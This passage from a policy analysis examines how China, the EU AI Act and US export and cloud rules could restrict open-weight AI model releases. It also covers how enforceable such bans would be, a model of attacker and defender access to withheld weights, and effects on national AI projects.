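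Chinese authorities would give up a lot by restricting releases broadly. A Chinese official claimed that the country's open models had been downloaded more than 10 billion times (Global Times, *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion*, 2026). Downloads exaggerate the number of users, since automated systems can fetch the same file many times. But Thorbecke, in *Why China can’t quit ‘open’ AI*, cites an investor's estimate that among startups that pitched to his firm and used open-source AI, about 80% relied on Chinese models. She adds that free models weaken the advantage American companies are trying to buy with enormous spending on data centres.

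The first reported registrations are consistent with China having a power to restrict releases that it has not used. On 22 October, six days after the announcement, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV said that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed the process for publishing models and licensing them abroad. The post, as quoted in The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026), describes a completed registration, although many headlines called it approval. MiniMax confirmed the next day that it had registered some recent and upcoming models, according to Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*. The inclusion of upcoming models suggests that the ministry did not want to delay them.

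This is still weak evidence about the most powerful models. Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026) notes that the state media report named no model versions or destination countries. DeepSeek had no model above two trillion parameters at the time, so its registration doesn't show how officials would treat a larger and more dangerous one.

Moonshot's release of K3.1 Pro on 5 November is a better test. The model is well above the size limit, and the registration duty had been in force for nearly three weeks. Chinese officials must have known the release was coming, since Moonshot had announced the date, and they let the company publish the open model most capable at hacking so far. Either they do not yet find that level of ability alarming, or Moonshot's filtering satisfied them. The second would be worse for future releases, because officials may later ask for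 heavier filtering.

Webster doubts that political dissent would trigger a crackdown, because the government already monitors what people do online and running the largest models takes millions of dollars' worth of hardware. He thinks a hacking threat to Chinese interests is a more plausible trigger. In August he noted that British and American testers had judged Chinese models well behind the frontier in hacking, but K3.1 Pro has since closed much of that gap. An attack on a Chinese bank with a Chinese open model would now be the most obvious reason for Beijing to restrict releases. The government would probably start by delaying individual models, because that would harm China much less than closing the whole industry.

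### Open-source exemptions under the EU's AI Act

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

Open-source developers don't have to provide the two sets of documentation or appoint a representative. To qualify, they must release the model under a licence that lets people use, change and redistribute it freely, and publish its weights and basic information about it. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary.

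They lose these exemptions if the model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. That is a tenth of China's compute threshold and about half of what the largest Chinese models are estimated to have used, so Kimi K3 is probably above it. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its abilities or number of users. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it does not pose such a risk, but the classification stands unless the Commission agrees.

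The paperwork is a minor burden for a company that can train a near-frontier model. The four duties that come with systemic risk matter more. The developer must test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft.

### What the duties mean after publication

These duties assume that a developer stays in control of its model, which is only partly true of open weights. Protecting the weights from theft has no purpose once they are public, so the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the duties, ends its security commitments at that point. Incident reporting becomes much harder, because the developer has to rely on victims, researchers and hosting companies to learn what happened.

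The duty to reduce risk is the most important one for open releases, because developers have to meet most of it before publication. Under the Code, developers should use safeguards that can withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, and consider how they plan to release the model. No published defence has come close to that standard for a capable open model. A developer that takes the Code seriously would therefore have to show that the risk is acceptable even after someone has removed the safeguards, much as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss. If it can't, the Code bars it from releasing the model in that form.

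The Act does not set a capability level above which publication is illegal, and developers make the first judgement about what is acceptable. It also imposes few duties on people who modify open models. Under the Commission's guidelines, they generally count as the developer of a new model only if the modification used more than a third of the original's training compute. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so whoever does it would not take on the developer's duties, though other laws may still apply.

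### The status of Mistral Large 4

Mistral Large 4 shows how much depends on a number that outsiders can't see. If the model trained on 20 trillion tokens of text, an assumed figure, the original run took about 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is under the line. But the Act also counts the computing used for later training and for generating artificial training data. The amount still needed to reach the line would be:

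$$10^{25} - 6.2 \times 10^{24} = 3.8 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

That is about 2.6 million hours on an H100 chip. Mistral could have used that much in the three weeks of extra training before it published the weights, if it ran about 5,200 H100s throughout. Reflection used far more compute than this on reinforcement learning for Beam. Large 4's training compute may therefore well be above 10²⁵ FLOP, but the model's systemic-risk status is unconfirmed without Mistral's own total.

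Mistral's Large 4 probably doesn't qualify for the open-source exemptions anyway, because its licence restricts selling access to the model and the Commission's guidelines don't count such licences as free and open-source. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same problem because of its terms for large hosting companies. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash is under the MIT licence and has a good claim to the exemptions if it stays below the compute threshold.

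If Large 4 is in the systemic-risk class, Mistral has to justify a release that it admits could make real attacks easier. The refusal rate it reports would be poor evidence. A better argument would be that K3.1 Pro and other open models already help attackers as much or more. Mistral could also ask for an exemption on these grounds, since under the Act the class is meant for models whose abilities match those of the most advanced ones.

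### The Commission's powers since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines. It can now also demand documents, test a model itself, and require the developer to reduce serious risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so even a startup with almost no sales could be fined up to €15 million.

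A recall order would do little once a model's weights are published, so the Commission would have to act before publication to keep attackers from getting it.

The European Commission may have enough warning to restrict a model before its release. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the AI Act's compute threshold, and it can learn this well before training ends. But the Act doesn't require approval before release, so the developer doesn't have to wait for an answer. The Commission would therefore need to recognise the danger while the model was still in training, or persuade the developer to delay the release while the Commission ran tests.

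The European Union has little political reason to start by restricting Mistral, Europe's only developer of large open models near the frontier. Blocking the release of Large 4 would hurt a company that European governments want to succeed, while stronger Chinese weights stayed available. The EU would have more reason to intervene if Mistral were about to publish a model more dangerous than any already open. Until then, the AI Act is more likely to slow an open release with testing and paperwork than to prevent it.

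## Whether a restriction would hold once one country adopts it

A government can stop developers in its own territory from publishing a model, but can do very little about copies of a model that is already public. A ban's effect therefore depends mostly on who would publish the next comparable model, and how soon. At present, an American ban would hardly delay the strongest open releases, because they come from China, while a Chinese ban would probably delay them by several months.

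In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers, Jennifer Tridgell and Chinmayi Sharma (2026) ask whether a government could implement a ban on open-weight models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of their weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Rules on developers and chips can prevent a new release, while rules on hosting sites, cloud providers and commercial users can only make existing copies harder to get or use.

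### Preventing a first publication

Before publication, the weights are on machines that one company controls, and a government can threaten that company with fines or prosecution. This makes the developer by far the most effective place to enforce a restriction. The weights could still get out, mainly through theft or leaks.

An export control on a model's weights would amount to a ban on publishing them, because the developer would have to check who receives the file and can't do that if anyone can download it. Just Security, a law and policy publication, warns that identity checks would destroy open access and that export controls would do little about domestic misuse.

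A developer might also move abroad to escape a ban. China's registration duty already covers deals that put Chinese AI technology under foreign control, even if no code crosses a border. The Indian Express' *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall* suggests this clause is aimed at companies like Manus, an AI startup that relocated to Singapore before Meta acquired it.

A government has no such control over foreign developers, but it may be able to limit their access to chips. The United States needs allies to do this. American Action Forum notes that the US has worked with the Netherlands and Japan since 2022 to keep critical chipmaking equipment from China. The November rule on remote access is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad that they can't buy.

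Chip controls can slow the training of the next model, but they can't stop a company from publishing one it has already trained. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) acknowledges that the controls limited Chinese companies' computing power, but notes that DeepSeek still released a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors. But Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* estimates that the latest controls, together with the crackdown on distillation, could widen the Chinese lag from between three and six months to about nine. DeepSeek is trying to move to Huawei's chips, which would make the controls less effective if Huawei can supply enough of them.

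### Suppressing copies afterwards

Hugging Face, the main site for hosting open models, would be the obvious first target for enforcement. Nvidia agreed to buy it in September 2026, which would give it an owner that needs American licences to sell many of its chips abroad, so the US government could probably get a file removed quickly. But Nvidia profits from open models and might resist.

Removing a file from one site wouldn't achieve much, because Chinese developers can also post weights on ModelScope, Alibaba's hosting site, and anyone can share them over BitTorrent, which has no central server to shut down. Even the 5.6 terabytes of Kimi K3.1 Pro would take only about 12 hours to download over a fast connection of one gigabit per second:

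$$\frac{5.6 \times 10^{12} \text{ bytes} \times 8}{10^{9} \text{ bits per second}} \approx 45{,}000 \text{ seconds}$$

China would have the same problem. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* cites a July Reuters report that officials had discussed limits on advanced models with several companies, but that the limits might apply only to future models.

A restriction would be easier to enforce on cloud providers, since few people own enough hardware for the largest models. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3. If those were H100s rented at $2 to $3 an hour each, they would cost roughly $3,000 to $4,600 a day. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* names Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks among the companies that can offer Chinese open models to their customers. A government could forbid all four from doing so,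 and they would probably obey.

Bare servers are harder to police because the provider often doesn't know which model a customer is running, and a job on 64 chips wouldn't stand out. International Center for Law & Economics researchers argue that chip controls are overrated in the debate, while cloud services, identity systems and monitoring are underrated. Their argument is good for models that stay on a provider's servers but weaker for open weights, since an attacker can buy hardware, rent it in another country or choose a smaller model.

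Businesses are easy to find and mostly follow the law, so a ban on commercial use would take many customers away from Chinese developers. It would also be expensive for those businesses. Uren reports that the House investigation found American models cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. But regulators would have trouble identifying which companies run Chinese models on their own hardware.

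Even a prominent model's origin may not be obvious. Rakuten AI 3.0, launched in March 2026 as Japan's largest model, received money from the Japanese government's AI programme. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, people learned from the model's configuration files that it was built on DeepSeek V3. A company that wanted to evade a ban could edit those files.

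Sharma concludes in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026) that a government can't embargo weights the way it can embargo telecoms equipment, and that a ban on downloads may not be lawful. She notes that every restriction Congress has enacted works through the government's own purchasing. One example is the order in the December 2025 defence bill to remove DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems within 30 days. Such rules protect the government from a model's flaws but don't stop anyone else from using it.

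### Who would publish the next model

If the United States alone banned open-weight releases of models above a danger threshold, it would not delay the strongest open models as long as Chinese companies publish them. The ban would matter if an American developer was about to take the lead, as Nvidia might with Nemotron 4 Ultra. If that model matched the closed frontier in hacking, a Chinese equivalent would probably follow in four to seven months, the lag that AISI measured, or about nine months on the more pessimistic estimate. If it was already a few months behind the frontier, the delay from the ban would be correspondingly shorter.

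Restrictions can also push customers abroad. After the June order against Anthropic, the Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", Lawfare reports. The American defence contractor Palantir recommended open-weight models to customers who wanted to control their own fate. Both companies had products to sell, so their marketing is evidence that competitors saw an opportunity, but it doesn't show how many customers moved.

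A ban by China alone would have a much larger effect, since Chinese developers supply practically all the up-to-date open models, according to Transpacifica. The next releases would come from Mistral, Reflection or Nvidia. Reflection aimed its Beam model at GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released four months before Beam's weights came out. If Beam is roughly as good, the best open models from outside China are about four months behind the Chinese ones, and the lag behind closed models would grow to:

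$$(4 \text{ to } 7) + 4 = 8 \text{ to } 11 \text{ months}$$

This rough estimate mixes a lag in hacking with a general comparison, and Beam scored clearly below Kimi K3 on coding. But it suggests releases within a year of the frontier could continue for a while without China. Nvidia's new models might then shorten the lag.

Beijing also couldn't take back models already released. Another developer with enough computing power could train K3.1 Pro further, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. A Chinese ban might therefore end new Chinese releases while others kept improving the existing models.

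Manhattan Institute researchers point out that American open releases are one-off decisions that other developers can't plan around. They propose giving leading laboratories legal protection to cooperate against theft and distillation. In return, the laboratories would publish capable open models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. These releases could replace some of the lost Chinese supply, although a strict evaluation would exclude the most capable models.

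If both countries restricted releases, Mistral would be the strongest open-weight developer left. The delay would be longer, and its length would depend on whether Mistral found a wealthy partner.

### Whom a delay would hold back

A delay of several months improves safety only if defenders gain more from it than attackers do. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this with two groups that look for a substitute when a developer withholds its weights: sophisticated attackers, such as states and organised criminals, and ordinary defenders, such as small companies and open-source maintainers. Either group might use another developer's release, for example, but attackers can also steal the weights or distil the model.

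The rates at which attackers and defenders find a substitute are λ_S and λ_D, and the average wait is one divided by the rate, in years. The discount rate ρ sets how much less the model counts a year of access the later it comes. If the developer publishes immediately, each group's access is worth 1/ρ discounted years. If it withholds the weights, group i's access is worth:

$$A_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\rho(\lambda_i + \rho)}$$

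Subtracting this from 1/ρ gives the access that the group loses:

$$\text{loss}_i = \frac{1}{\lambda_i + \rho}$$

A higher substitution rate means a smaller loss of access, so withholding reduces attackers' access more than defenders' exactly when λ_S < λ_D. In Commey's baseline, attackers find substitutes faster, so defenders lose more access. He also gives an example in which defenders find substitutes much faster.

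| | Baseline | Defenders find substitutes faster |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' rate, λ_S | 0.95 | 0.2 |
| Defenders' rate, λ_D | 0.70 | 1.5 |
| Attackers' average wait | 1.05 years | 5 years |
| Defenders' average wait | 1.43 years | 0.67 years |
| Attackers' loss, with ρ = 0.35 | 0.77 discounted years | 1.82 discounted years |
| Defenders' loss, with ρ = 0.35 | 0.95 discounted years | 0.54 discounted years |
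| Attackers still without a substitute after one year | 39% | 82% |
| Defenders still without a substitute after one year | 50% | 22% |

In the baseline, withholding the weights hurts defenders more. In the other case, publishing them would give attackers about 3.7 times as much additional capability as it would give defenders after one year, if the model were equally useful to both.

The condition on the two rates doesn't settle whether to publish. Publication also reaches opportunistic attackers, who wouldn't go to much trouble to find a substitute, and nobody can undo it. On the other side, many independent defenders may protect software that a few selected ones would never look at. Commey shows that in a simplified version of the model, there can be a threshold rate:

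$$\lambda_S^* = \rho \, \frac{\theta}{1 - \theta}$$

Withholding is better than publishing if the rate at which attackers find substitutes is below this threshold, and worse above it. Here θ is the yearly advantage of withholding when sophisticated attackers have no other source, divided by the yearly harm they would do with the model. If θ is one half and ρ is 0.35, the threshold is also 0.35, at which attackers take almost three years on average to find a substitute. If θ is 1 or more, withholding is always better, however fast they find one.

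Commey's full model compares permanent controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by publication, immediate publication with safeguards, and immediate publication with few restrictions. In the baseline, the best policy is to give selected defenders access for 1.72 years and then publish, even though withholding delays defenders more than attackers. But that policy only narrowly beats immediate publication with safeguards, with a welfare score of −1.067 against −1.112. The 1.72 years is close to the two-year maximum Commey allowed, and he warns against treating it as a recommendation.

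A head start helps only if defenders finish deploying their protection before attackers get a substitute or the developer publishes. If defenders deploy at rate μ and have early access for τ years, the chance of this is:

$$P = \frac{\mu}{\mu + \lambda_S}\left(1 - e^{-(\mu + \lambda_S)\tau}\right)$$

With the baseline rates of μ = 2.5 and λ_S = 0.95, a three-week delay like the one for GLM-5.3 would succeed about 13% of the time, and a six-month delay about 60%. A ban that delayed the next comparable release by six months could therefore be useful, but only if selected defenders had the model in the meantime and so got a head start.

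These numbers are illustrations, since nobody has measured the inputs. Commey lists six unknowns:

- how long sophisticated attackers need to find an adequate substitute
- how long defenders need, and what it costs them
- how quickly access turns into working protection
- how many attackers only an easy public release would enable, and how much harm they would do
- how much extra protection comes from having many defenders, and how the cost of protection compares with the cost of attack
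- how often closed providers block legitimate security work, and how long an exception takes

Which policy is best depends heavily on the assumptions. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of inputs, and permanent controlled access was best in 18.3% of them. With a wider range of inputs, the figure rose to 32.3%. These percentages are shares of the combinations he chose, so they don't measure how likely each policy is to be right.

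The model also assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. In practice, the most likely substitute is a rival's open release, which both get on the same day. The difference between them would then depend more on who can afford to run that release and use it well. A small hospital may not be able to rent 64 chips, let alone hire people to turn the output into working patches, while a state agency can do both.

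### Governments that want AI they control

Restrictions would also affect governments that are building national AI systems on other countries' weights. An index of national AI projects outside the United States and China lists 139 in 56 jurisdictions, according to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*. Fifty are language models, and developers have disclosed how they are building 40 of them. Nineteen of those 40 start from an open-weight model, 17 start from scratch, and four do both, so more than half depend at least partly on weights that someone else published.

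Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes the wish for national control over AI as a once niche concern that many countries now share. Published weights offer some of that control. Sharma reports that people in Malaysia have described Chinese open models as "something you can control", and that Southeast Asia's main regional models deliberately use a mix of American and Chinese base models.

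These governments' current systems would keep running under a Chinese ban but gradually become outdated because, as Sharma notes, they still depend on the next release. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in October 2026, considers what China's draft controls could mean for AI sovereignty.

The Indian Express describes the draft's exemption for apps and programming interfaces as a way to keep foreign users dependent on a Chinese provider. If Beijing stopped publishing weights but kept selling access, foreign governments could still use the newest Chinese model but would lose the independence that made open weights attractive. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* reports that Indian businesses already face uncertainty about future releases (Shivam, 2026).

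These governments have little reason to help enforce a ban that takes away their best starting point for a national model. Some might host copies themselves or help pay for a replacement. Nvidia would probably welcome them as customers, since it already sells chips for such projects. But most of these governments would still need a supplier, because they lack the money or skill to build a model near the frontier.

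Sharma reports that Malaysia announced a national AI system in 2025 that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under pressure from Washington. This is some evidence that the United States can discourage official use abroad, but stopping Malaysian companies from downloading the same model would be much harder.

### Talks between the United States and China

After Trump met Xi in September 2026, the two governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on advanced AI. As of early December, neither had announced a joint limit on open weights. If an attack used a published model, the two sides could share information about it through the incident channel.

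A joint limit would solve much of the displacement problem, but China would lose more from it than the United States would. American companies have the strongest closed models and could keep selling access to them, while China would give up a source of influence that it is building. In July, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, and an article in Homeland Security News Wire predicts that the organization will carry Chinese AI abroad. The article adds that an institution that can distribute a resource can also ration it, so Beijing might prefer to decide alone which models other countries get.

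A narrow agreement on biological weapons, which Amodei also considers possible, seems more realistic, because neither country gains influence by helping people make them. An agreement on hacking would be harder to reach, since both governments have reasons to want strong offensive tools.

An agreement not to publish certain models would be unusually easy to check, because an open release is visible to everyone, while a secret training run can stay hidden for months. But a violation would be discovered only when it was too late to recall the model, and a government could blame a leak. The United States and China would also need the European Union to join. Otherwise, Mistral could legally publish a model that neither Moonshot nor Nvidia was allowed to release.
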